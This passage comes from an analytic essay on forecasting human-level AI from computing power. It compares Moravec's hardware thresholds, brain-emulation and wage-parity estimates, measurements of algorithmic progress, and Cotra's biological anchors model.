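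Moravec's hardware dates also varied with the doubling time. Personal computers in 1999 were a million times too weak, a gap of about 20 doublings. He reported that computing power for a given price had doubled every year during the 1990s, a pace that would close the gap by 2019. But he wrote that it would take 30 or 40 years "at the present pace", which better fits the doubling times of 18 months and two years that he gave for earlier decades. Another version of the article, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, gives two or three decades for closing the same gap.

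### Separating detail from the class of machine

Hanson asked Moravec whether progress in AI depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the most powerful one that any researcher could use. Moravec answered with a simple model in which the price of computing halves every year and human performance takes 100 million MIPS. A thousand researchers with workstations costing $100,000 a year each, which start at 100 MIPS, have enough computing power in year 20. Ten researchers with supercomputers costing $10 million a year each have it in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, but in his model the larger budget per researcher brings the hardware date forward by six years.

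Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report on brain emulation gives dates for several levels of detail and two classes of machine. AI Impacts lists the dates for the three levels that workshop participants found most plausible:

| What the model includes | FLOP/s | Supercomputer | Commodity computer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons and their spikes | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 | 23 years |
| Electrical behaviour within neurons | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 | 35 years |
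| The chemistry of metabolism as well | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 | 43 years |

Going from the least to the most detailed of these models adds 25 years on supercomputers and 45 on commodity computers. At a fixed level of detail, switching from supercomputers to commodity computers adds 23 to 43 years. The choice of machine therefore matters about as much as seven orders of magnitude of biological detail. The difference between the machines grows with the level of detail because the dates are based on a tenfold improvement about every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for commodity computers.

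Sandberg and Bostrom label both sets of dates with a budget of $1 million, but this doesn't seem right for the supercomputers. The same table has supercomputers reaching 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, the year that Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos that cost about $100 million, reached that speed. A $1 million machine would have been about a hundred times slower. It would reach 10^18 FLOP/s in about 2026 instead of 2019, according to the price trend in the report's appendix.

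*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* concludes that emulating a human brain should be possible before mid-century if a model of the electrical behaviour within neurons is enough. Its projection that supercomputers will be powerful enough by 2033 supports this, but its projection of 2068 for commodity computers doesn't.

Supercomputers have since improved more slowly than assumed. In *June 2026* (2026), TOP500's ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, China's LineShine leads with 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is about 2,100 times the speed of Roadrunner 18 years earlier, or a tenfold improvement every 5.4 years. If that pace continues, the fastest machine will reach 10^22 FLOP/s in about 2046 and 10^25 in about 2062, which is 13 and 18 years later than the dates in the table.

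### Parity at a human wage

A price for the machine can also come from what a person costs. The calculation by AI Impacts, which put parity between 14 years before 2017 and 41 years after it, takes a wage of about $100 an hour and assumes that hardware lasts three years and runs day and night:

```
budget           = $100 × 24 × 365 × 3    ≈ $2.6 million
brain            = 10^16 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s
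threshold        = brain / budget         ≈ 4 to 130 billion FLOP/s per dollar
hardware in 2017                          ≈ 0.3 to 30 billion FLOP/s per dollar
```

The earliest date combines the lowest threshold with the best hardware, which was already 7.5 times better than it needed to be. The latest date combines the highest threshold with the worst hardware, which had to improve 433-fold. Each date then depends on the yearly growth factor:

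| Case | Growth of 1.16 a year | Growth of 1.78 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, best hardware | 14 years before 2017 | 3 to 4 years before 2017 |
| High threshold, worst hardware | 41 years after 2017 | 10 to 11 years after 2017 |

The latest date for parity is 2058 if hardware improves at the slow rate and around 2027 or 2028 if it improves at the fast rate, assuming the same brain estimate, wage and starting hardware. The slow rate is based on the years just before 2017, and the fast rate on the longer-term trend.

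The wage has a similar effect. If the worker costs $10 an hour instead of $100, the hardware has to deliver ten times the performance per dollar. This adds 15.5 years at the slow rate and 4 at the fast one.

AI Impacts also replaced the endpoints with probability distributions, which gave a range of −14 to 22 years. A much wider set of estimates for the brain gave −31 to 99 years. AI Impacts weighted the narrower set at 60% and the wider at 40%, and arrived at a 30% chance that parity had already happened, 45% that it would happen by 2040 and 25% that it would take longer.

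### Measuring communication instead of arithmetic

The brain's figure of 10^16 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s began as an estimate of communication. The Graph500 benchmark measures how long a computer takes to search a large random network outwards from one point until it has followed every connection. The score is in traversed edges per second (TEPS).

A brain can't run the benchmark, so AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) treats each synapse as a connection and each spike that arrives there as one traversal. The published range corresponds to 0.1 to 2 spikes per second:

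```
low end  = 1.8 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 = 1.8 × 10^13 TEPS
high end = 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 2   = 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS
```

Communication has some advantages as a measure. Spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance signals, and neuroscientists can estimate how much information spikes contain more easily than they can say what counts as an operation. AI Impacts estimates that at least 10% of the brain's energy goes to communication, so communication could well be a bottleneck in the brain, as it often is in large computers.

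The comparison leaves out communication inside neurons and assumes that following a connection in the benchmark is equivalent to sending a spike. Each point in the benchmark's network also has about 32 connections, while a neuron has several thousand.

In late 2014 the American supercomputer Sequoia reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, above the low estimate for the brain. At 2015 prices, matching the brain's performance cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour, or 47 to 1,700 times the $100 an hour allowed for a human. AI Impacts assumed that TEPS per dollar would grow tenfold every four years and expected the cost to fall to the human level in seven to fourteen years, between 2022 and 2029. If the price of TEPS instead fell tenfold every 10 to 16 years, the range AI Impacts later reported for recent FLOP/s prices, the cost would take 17 to 52 years to fall to that level, until between 2032 and 2067.

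Individual machines have improved a great deal since then. A single node in Changsha leads Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by energy efficiency on small networks, with 1.8 × 10^12 TEPS on 83 watts. Its speed is a tenth of the low estimate for the brain and about a thirteenth of Sequoia's score. On AI Impacts' figures, the brain, at 20 watts, would still be 40 to 1,400 times as efficient.

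Ten such nodes would not necessarily match even the low estimate, because passing data between them takes time, which the benchmark is designed to measure. The Changsha node also searched a network of only 67 million points. If that network had the benchmark's usual number of connections, the brain has more than 100,000 times as many, so a brain-sized network would strain the machine's memory far more.

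To convert its estimate into FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared the TEPS and FLOP/s scores of eight supercomputers. The median machine performed at 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, or one traversed connection for every 526 operations. Applying this ratio to the brain gives about 10^16 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s, the range used in the wage calculation. AI Impacts says it did not investigate whether the brain has a similar ratio.

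There is no obvious reason why it should. The ratio depends on how much engineers spend on processors and how much on the links between them, and supercomputer buyers want a lot of arithmetic. If each spike at a synapse counted as one operation, as in Carlsmith's low estimate, the same biological data would give 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The wage threshold would then be at most 0.24 billion FLOP/s per dollar, which is below even the worst hardware in the 2017 range. The 41-year wait would disappear, because parity would have come before 2017 in every case.

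### Whether current machines have reached parity

LineShine's scores on three benchmarks show how much the answer depends on the measure. High Performance Linpack (HPL), which determines the main TOP500 ranking, has a computer solve a dense set of equations with 64-bit numbers. HPL-MxP allows less precise numbers for part of the work. HPCG uses equations in which most coefficients are zero, so processors spend more time waiting for data. The HPL-MxP score comes from TOP500's announcement of the June list, and the HPCG score from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).

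| Benchmark | LineShine's FLOP/s | Compared with 10^18 | Compared with 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPL-MxP | 7.92 × 10^18 | 8 times above | 1,300 times below |
| HPL | 2.198 × 10^18 | 2 times above | 4,500 times below |
| HPCG | 2.2 × 10^16 | 45 times below | 450,000 times below |

LineShine passes the 10^15 that Carlsmith thought more likely than not to be enough on all three benchmarks. It also passes Moravec's 10^14 on all three, if one instruction is roughly equivalent to one FLOP. It falls far short of the 10^22 for electrical detail on every benchmark, and whether it has reached the 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons depends on the benchmark. The highest score is 360 times the lowest, an increase that would take 17 years if speed doubles every two years.

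The HPL and HPCG records have also grown at different rates. LineShine is about five times as fast as Fugaku, the Japanese supercomputer of 2020, on HPL but only 1.4 times as fast on HPCG. If the HPCG record kept growing at that rate, it would take more than 70 years to reach 10^18. Two machines are too few to establish a trend, but a forecaster could use them to place parity with a spiking model either in the present or at the end of the century, depending on the benchmark.

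Few people can afford a leading supercomputer, so a test of parity at the price of human labour has to use a single chip. Zanichelli and colleagues put xAI's Colossus at over 10^20 FLOP/s from 100,000 chips, which works out at about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip with 16-bit numbers. Moravec asked for only a tenth of that power, but he expected a whole computer to provide it for $1,000. The V100 chip, which Carlsmith put at about 10^14 FLOP/s, cost about $10,000 in 2020.

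By the AI Impacts standard, hardware reaches parity when $2.6 million buys as much computing power as a brain. Matching the brain would take 10 chips of 10^15 FLOP/s at the low end of AI Impacts' range and 340 at the high end. Each chip, including its share of the memory, networking and other equipment, would therefore have to cost less than about $260,000 at the low end and $7,700 at the high end. The high end requires a chip ten times as fast as a V100 for less than a V100 cost in 2020.

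Moravec also set a threshold for memory, which FLOP/s comparisons leave out. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes, and noted that this came to one megabyte per MIPS of his speed estimate, 100 million MIPS. Computers had kept to about that ratio throughout their history, so he expected memory and speed to reach the human level together. Memory now grows more slowly than arithmetic speed, so a forecaster can no longer assume that a computer that meets his speed threshold will also have enough memory.

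### When growth makes errors cheap

Forecasters usually answer doubts about the threshold by arguing that, if computing power grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimate for the brain moves the date by only a few years. Sandberg and Bostrom made this argument in 2008, writing that exact numbers were unnecessary because another order of magnitude would add only about five years.

The argument is correct for a fast and steady trend, but the same error costs more years when growth is slower:

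| Trend | Years per tenfold improvement | Cost of an error of 10 times | Cost of 10^4 times | Cost of 10^7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's yearly doubling in the 1990s | 3.3 | 3 years | 13 years | 23 years |
| AI Impacts, longer run | 4 | 4 years | 16 years | 28 years |
| Fastest supercomputers, 2008 to 2026 | 5.4 | 5 years | 22 years | 38 years |
| AI Impacts, slow end just before 2017 | 16 | 16 years | 64 years | 112 years |

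An error of 10^4 is as wide as Carlsmith's preferred range, and an error of 10^7 equals the gap between the lowest and highest of the three levels of detail that the 2008 workshop favoured. Even at Moravec's pace, the larger error would delay a forecast date of 2050 by 23 years. At the slow pace, it would push the date into the next century.

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, expected computing power per dollar to keep growing fast. He reported that it had been rising a thousandfold every 20 years, and more recently every 10. He recalled that engineers in the mid-1970s had warned that progress would end when the smallest details on chips approached 3 micrometres, and that similar warnings had appeared in 1996 at around 0.1 micrometres. The industry had solved the earlier problems with techniques that already existed in laboratories, and he thought it would do so again. He even expected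 the doubling time to get shorter.

Computing power kept growing, but by 2017 the recent price trend that AI Impacts reported was three to five times slower than Moravec's yearly doubling. A longer history doesn't settle which pace to use. Sandberg and Bostrom fitted price trends to different 20-year periods and found that a tenfold improvement took about 4.4, 8.7 or 3.5 years, depending on the period.

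If hardware progress slows, an error in the estimated threshold also shifts the forecast year more the further away the threshold is. Suppose hardware improves tenfold every four years for 12 years, and then tenfold every 16 years. A threshold 1,000 times above present hardware is 12 years away. If the true threshold is 10,000 times above, it is 28 years away, so an error of one order of magnitude moves the date by 16 years, instead of the 4 it would have without the slowdown. If growth stopped after those 12 years, computers at that price would never reach the higher threshold.

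## Measuring software by the computing power it saves

A date for hardware parity is a date for human-level AI only if the software is as good as the brain's by then. AI Impacts defines such software as software that uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does. To apply this definition, someone would divide the FLOP/s the brain uses for a behaviour by the FLOP/s a program uses for the same behaviour. A ratio of one would mean parity, and a higher ratio would mean the program is more efficient than the brain.

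Comparing a program's efficiency with the brain's requires knowing how much computing power each needs for the same task, and neither number is available. Estimates for the brain differ by several orders of magnitude, and the program's number doesn't exist until someone has written a program that can do the task. If a program fails at the task, the failure alone doesn't show whether the program is a thousand times less efficient than the brain or would fail on any computer.

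Even for a task that programs already do well, the ratio depends on guesswork. When Carlsmith compared an image-recognition network with the visual cortex, he had to guess how much of the cortex does the same job as the network.

### How hardware and software trade off

The trade-off between hardware and software is easiest to see on a chart with computing power along the bottom and software efficiency up the side. Each curve joins the combinations that perform equally well. The curves slope downwards because a smaller computer needs a more efficient program to get the same result.

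One of these curves represents human-level performance. It includes the point where hardware and software both equal the brain's, along with many other combinations. Suppose the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s. A program 1% as efficient as the brain would reach human level on a computer with 10^17 FLOP/s, and a program 100 times as efficient would reach it with 10^13 FLOP/s. Human-level AI could therefore arrive with hardware worse than the brain's and software better, or the reverse.

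If better software reduces the computing power needed by the same factor on every machine, then a program ten times as efficient gives the same gain as a computer ten times as fast. Forecasters rely on this equivalence when they multiply the two gains to get effective compute.

The real curves may not be so regular. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy asked whether chatbots like Eliza, a 1960s program that mostly turned users' statements back into questions, could compete with GPT-3 however much hardware they ran on. If they couldn't, the curve flattens out, and no amount of hardware can make up for software below a certain quality. Mark Xu replied that each algorithm has a range within which more computing power helps a lot, beyond which the returns fall steeply. In his view, new algorithms help mainly by extending that range.

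AI Impacts roughly infers from this trade-off that if hardware mattered much more than software, human-level AI should appear at about the same time as human-level hardware. In 2017, AI Impacts thought human-level hardware might already exist without any such AI, and took this as some evidence that hardware doesn't matter that much more than software.

### McCarthy against Moravec

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, thought software was the whole problem. Moravec recalled McCarthy writing in many essays that existing computers were sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly estimated at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

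McCarthy still held this view decades later. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that if a computer needs a huge amount of computation to do as well as a person, its programmers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. His example was chess, where people divide a position into parts and analyse each one, while programs treat the position as a whole and compensate with thousands or millions of times as much computation. He expected better understanding to lead to equally strong programs that did far less computation.

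Moravec had come to the opposite view in the early 1970s, when he was writing programs that judged distance from pairs of images. The laboratory's PDP-10 was far too slow to do even this in real time, so he concluded that it was much further from doing the work of a whole nervous system. He thought later events supported him, since robots began to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances at speed in the 1990s, when the computers available to roboticists sped up from 1 MIPS to 100.

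McCarthy and Moravec disagreed about how much computing power the best possible program would need to reach human level. AI researchers' computers in the 1970s carried out about 10^6 instructions per second, while Moravec later estimated the brain's equivalent at 10^14. If that estimate is right, a human-level program could run on those computers, as McCarthy thought possible, only if it were 100 million times as efficient as the brain. Nobody has shown that such a program is impossible, because nobody knows the minimum computation that human abilities require.

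Moravec could forecast a year for human-level AI by extrapolating hardware prices. McCarthy reported that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were needed, and concluded that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive.

Carl Shulman made a modern version of Moravec's case in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay. Over the history of AI, computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. He thought that plausible ways of dividing credit for AI's progress gave more of it to hardware. Kosoy objected that algorithms keep improving even when the number of researchers stays fixed. Settling the disagreement requires measuring how much algorithms have improved.

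### Counting the computation saved

Researchers can compare a program with earlier programs, though not with the brain. They fix a level of performance, record the least computing power needed to reach it each year, and call the fall in that amount algorithmic progress.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, took as their fixed level the accuracy of AlexNet, a network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. It labelled photographs from a large collection called ImageNet and had the right label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks from scratch, stopped each one when it matched AlexNet, and counted the operations used. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations, so the total saving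 was 44-fold. Spread over seven years, this gives:

```
halving time = months × log 2 / log(total saving)
             = 84 × 0.301 / 1.643
             ≈ 15 months
```

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" reports that the computing power needed to train an image classifier to a fixed level of accuracy halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, or fell about 1.7-fold a year. Over the same seven years, Moore's law in its original form, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, would have made hardware 11 times as efficient.

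The measured saving is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the images, and the remaining passes added 0.3 percentage points. If its designers had stopped at 62, the measured saving would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also found that the newer networks often looked two to four times as efficient when the learning rate, which sets how much a network changes at each training step, followed a smoother schedule.

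The rate also varies between tasks:

| Task and level | Saving | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, AlexNet's level | 44 times | 2012 to 2019 | 16 months |
| Image recognition, level of a 2015 network | 10 times | 4 years | 17 months |
| Translation | 61 times | 3 years | 6 months |
| The board game Go | 8 times | 1 year | 4 months |
| The video game Dota 2 | 5 times | 2 months | 25 days |

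Hernandez and Brown warn that the figures for Go and Dota mostly come from single research groups improving their own systems over short periods, so they aren't comparable with a trend across a whole field. All the tasks had also attracted heavy investment and shown large progress, and Hernandez and Brown thought progress on some reasoning tasks might be much slower.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found faster progress in image recognition by fitting a statistical model to published results. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a fixed accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The estimated halving time varies with the accuracy chosen, from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy on the first guess to 5.4 months at 84% and 0.67 months, or about 20 days, at 88%. These estimates imply yearly savings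 in computing power of about 3-fold at 60% accuracy and about 250,000-fold at 88%.

These differences arise because old networks can reach an easy level with some extra computing power, so the newer algorithms look only modestly better. At a hard level, an old network might need an almost unlimited amount, so the newer algorithms get nearly all the credit. Cotra based her rate mainly on the AlexNet result, and Astral Codex Ten attributes much of the error in her forecast to that choice.

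### Chess at the level of 1995 and of 2015

Chess gives a longer history and shows that the chosen level can reverse the answer to the question that divided McCarthy and Moravec. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with Stockfish 8, from about 20 years later. He avoided more recent versions of Stockfish because their neural networks take a lot of computation to develop.

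He first asked how much cheaper it would have been to win in 1995 with modern software or hardware. With modern software, a team could have won using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, and with modern hardware it could have won for well under a thousandth of what the winner spent on computing. By this measure, hardware contributed far more than software, which halved the computing power needed only about every three and a half years.

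He then asked what it took to play at the 2015 level. By this measure, software looked far more important, because the old programs essentially couldn't reach that level by running on larger machines.

Charlie Steiner suggested a formula that would produce this pattern. Leaving out the constants, he guessed from a graph that playing strength grows as follows:

```
strength                = log(log(computing power)) + time
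if log(computing power) = time, then
strength                = log(time) + time
gain per unit of time   = 1/time + 1
```

The 1/time term comes from hardware and the 1 from software. Early on, hardware contributes more. Its contribution then shrinks, even though computing power is still growing exponentially, while software's contribution stays the same. Steiner had only looked at the graph by eye and expected other problems to behave differently.

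Shulman added that new algorithms often work poorly on old hardware, so some apparent software progress is adaptation to larger machines. Steiner replied that modern Stockfish beat historical programs even with the same resources, except on computers so old that they didn't have enough memory to load it.

### Estimates for language models

Language models have the same problems, and their developers often don't publish how much computation they used. Most estimates therefore come from statistical comparisons of existing models.

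The most cited estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. According to MIT CSAIL, a computer science laboratory whose researchers worked on the paper, the team collected data on over 200 language models released since 2012 and fitted an equation relating performance to computing power, data and time. They estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, an almost threefold drop each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not later training to follow instructions or reason.

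*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), of which Ho was also an author, combines many tests into a single capability score, so it can follow progress after individual tests become too easy. The score rises by 0.168 units each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). At fixed compute, better software adds 0.297 units a year. The saving is therefore:

```
yearly saving = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6
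```

Estimates from different families of models range from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold. Among models with the best algorithms of their time, the central estimate is about 9-fold, with a range of 3- to 40-fold.

The highest of the recent estimates measures a different quantity, which is how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. It comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk. For each score on a widely used index, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction a year, and an average using his own weights was about 60-fold.

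Catching up may be easier than reaching a level first. Once a strong model exists, developers know that the result is possible and can train a smaller model on its output. Estimates also vary widely between neighbouring levels. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a yearly saving of about 30,000-fold for a score of 45 and 2-fold for a score of 50, though the latter estimate rested on only two models. Readers objected that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests, and that newer models use more computation when they answer, which training compute doesn't include. Scher expected a saving of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

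Reviews from 2026 have not narrowed the range much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold a year, citing research from 2024. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, adds a guess of about 4-fold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3-fold based on the prices of open models. Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a higher figure, about 10-fold with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, because it includes the training that follows pre-training. Its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says the guess might change from day to day.

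| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Saving per year | Years for a thousandfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training to a given level of performance | 3 times | 6.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training to a given score across many tests | 6 times | 3.9 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, to a given capability | 10 times | 3.0 |
| MIRI, median | Matching a score that another model has reached | 16 times | 2.5 |
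| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 60 times | 1.7 |

The times that the central figures imply for a thousandfold saving in computing power differ by less than five years. The uncertainty within a single estimate is wider. Epoch AI's interval implies that the same saving could take anywhere from less than two years to 10 years.

Some of the measured progress may also depend on the growth of computing power itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compares modern language models with LSTMs, the older type of network that Transformers replaced. At about 10^15 FLOP of training compute, all the innovations they tested together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 8. When they extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, roughly what it took to train GPT-3 in 2020, the factor was over 20,000. The change from LSTMs to Transformers accounted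 for 72% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data accounted for most of the rest.

If this is right, much of the yearly saving came from using a few old ideas on ever larger computers, so measured progress in software would slow down if computing power stopped growing. A forecaster who extrapolates hardware and software separately would miss this. The evidence is limited because the largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP and the extrapolation covers another five orders of magnitude. The explanation is also incomplete. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year before the article without much growth in training compute, and thinks better training data is a more likely cause. Most of these estimates count better data as algorithmic progress, even when the algorithm hasn't changed.

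### A rate with no threshold

Suppose researchers agreed that software becomes exactly 10 times as efficient each year. If today's programs were a thousandth as efficient as the brain across everything people do, they would match it in three years. If they were a billionth as efficient, it would take nine. If they lacked an idea that some human abilities require on any computer, however powerful, the rate would give no date. Measurements of algorithmic progress can't distinguish between these cases, because they compare programs only with earlier programs.

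Effective compute has the same limitation. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the largest AI experiments used 300,000 times as much computing power in 2018 as in 2012, and that algorithms had become 25 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. That increase is measured from 2012, and nobody knows how efficient the software of that year was compared with the brain's.

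The measured rate may not apply to progress toward human-level software, because researchers can start measuring it only after some system has reached the chosen level. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold saving leaves out whatever AlexNet saved over earlier methods. They guessed that DQN, an earlier program that learned to play video games, might have needed at least 1,000 times as much computation to play Go as well as AlphaGo, the first system to master the game. They suspected that efficiency often improves faster before a capability appears than afterwards.

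To turn a rate of algorithmic progress into a year, a forecaster needs a threshold from another source, such as an estimate of the computation required to train a human-level system with a particular year's methods.

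## Training compute as the threshold: the biological anchors forecast

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used training compute as the threshold. She estimated how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) system with 2020 methods. She called her estimates biological anchors because each one starts from something in nature, such as the computation a brain does while a child grows up.

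### From running a brain to training one

Moravec's threshold was the computing power needed to run a program as capable as a brain, and somebody still had to write the program. Cotra's threshold includes much of the work of finding it. A neural network has parameters, numbers that set the strength of its connections, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts them a little after each batch of examples to reduce the network's errors. The developer needs enough examples and computing power, but doesn't have to write the network's rules or understand how the finished network works. Part of the difficulty that McCarthy saw in software can therefore be measured in FLOP.

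A threshold based on training compute is much harder to reach. At its theoretical 10^20 FLOP/s, xAI's Colossus has 100,000 times the computing power that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to run a brain. Training at one of Cotra's middle estimates, 3 × 10^34 FLOP, would take the same cluster almost 10 million years.

The calculation still omits some of the difficulty of developing the software. Gradient descent might keep settling on inferior programs and never find a transformative one, however long it ran. Cotra saw no strong reason to expect this, since the method had already produced many kinds of useful programs, but she allowed for the possibility. Her estimates also assume that developers will have the data and training environments they need.

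### The anchors based on neural networks

Three of Cotra's six anchors are estimates of the compute needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain. For these, she started from 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied by ten to allow for less efficient designs, which gave 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a system takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Based on the networks of the time, she assumed about 30 operations per parameter per second, so the system would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

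Larger networks need more training examples, and some examples take longer than others. Cotra measured their length by the effective horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the system better or worse. For predicting the next word of a text, the horizon may be about a second. If a system spends subjective years trying to prove a theorem and gets feedback only at the end, the horizon is years long.

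One of her worked examples puts the number of horizons needed at 1,700 times the number of parameters to the power 0.8. With a horizon of one year, this gives:

```
training FLOP      = FLOP per subjective second
                   × seconds per horizon
                   × number of horizons

number of horizons = 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8      ≈ 6 × 10^14
training FLOP      ≈ 10^16 × 3 × 10^7 × 6 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^38
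```

Cotra used a probability distribution for each input instead of a single value, and got a median of about 10^38 FLOP for long horizons. The median is 3 × 10^34 FLOP for her medium horizons, which centre on about nine hours, and 10^31 FLOP for her short horizons, which centre on 32 seconds.

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. The case for a long horizon begins with how slowly gradient descent learns. A professional video game player trains for a few years, whereas AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, had 400,000 subjective years of practice. Cotra thought a transformative system would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. She also thought training would have to produce this ability, because researchers were unlikely to design it by hand. Natural selection had produced it in animals whose generations lasted months or years, so training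 might need feedback over similar periods.

However, developers may find ways to avoid such long training examples. People can reward behaviour they expect to be useful later, as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth. A skill learned on short tasks may also carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty.

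Training will probably mix tasks of different lengths, so the average horizon depends on the mixture. In one of Cotra's examples, a fixed share of the data goes to tasks of one second, the same share of what remains goes to tasks ten times as long, and so on up to about 32 years. If the share is 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute. Nobody had measured what the share would be for a transformative system.

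### The other anchors and their weights

The lifetime anchor bases its estimate of training compute on the computation a brain does before adulthood. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, because AI systems need far more experience than people do and babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language.

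Cotra's genome anchor keeps the brain's computing power and a horizon of years. But it assumes that the system needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, because natural selection searched among compact genomes that build large brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a network this compact. She thought the anchor more plausible as an estimate of how much of the training has to involve long horizons.

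The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Very small animals are so numerous that Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm:

```
time since the first neurons             ≈ 10^16 seconds
animals alive at any moment              ≈ 10^21
computation per animal                   ≈ 10^4 FLOP/s
total = 10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4             = 10^41 FLOP
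```

Cotra then ruled out thresholds below 10^23 FLOP, about what AlphaStar's training had used, and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. AlphaStar had cost about $1 million to train, so she reasoned that if a few hundred times as much computation could produce a transformative system, some company would probably have paid for it already. These adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

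| Anchor | Median training FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | No estimate | 10% |

Cotra chose the weights by judgement and expected other people's intuitions about them to differ. Later summaries don't always match her report. The 2026 review by Astral Codex Ten lists five anchors and gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, 10,000 times her figure. Epoch AI's summary gives weights of 15% for short horizons and 20% for long ones, with medians of 10^32 and 10^37 FLOP.

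### Turning the anchors into a year

The second half of the model estimates how much training a developer could afford each year. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra expected the computation in the largest training runs to grow rapidly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. She combined three trends:

| Trend | Assumed pace | Yearly factor | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computing | Halves every 2.5 years | 1.32 | Levels off after a millionfold fall |
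| Spending on one training run | Doubles every 2 years after 2025 | 1.41 | 1% of the largest country's GDP |
| Efficiency of algorithms | Doubles every 2 to 3 years | 1.26 to 1.41 | Depends on the anchor |

Combined, these rates make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year after 2025. For each year, the model calculates how much effective compute a developer could buy and adds up the probabilities of all thresholds at or below that amount. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together have 35% of the weight, and adding the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%. The forecast should therefore reach 50% roughly when developers can afford medium-horizon training, though the distributions overlap.

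The forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. It could not exceed 90%, because Cotra assumed there would be no transformative AI this century if the threshold was higher than every anchor predicted. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had. She described the estimates as "very much in flux" when she released the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*.

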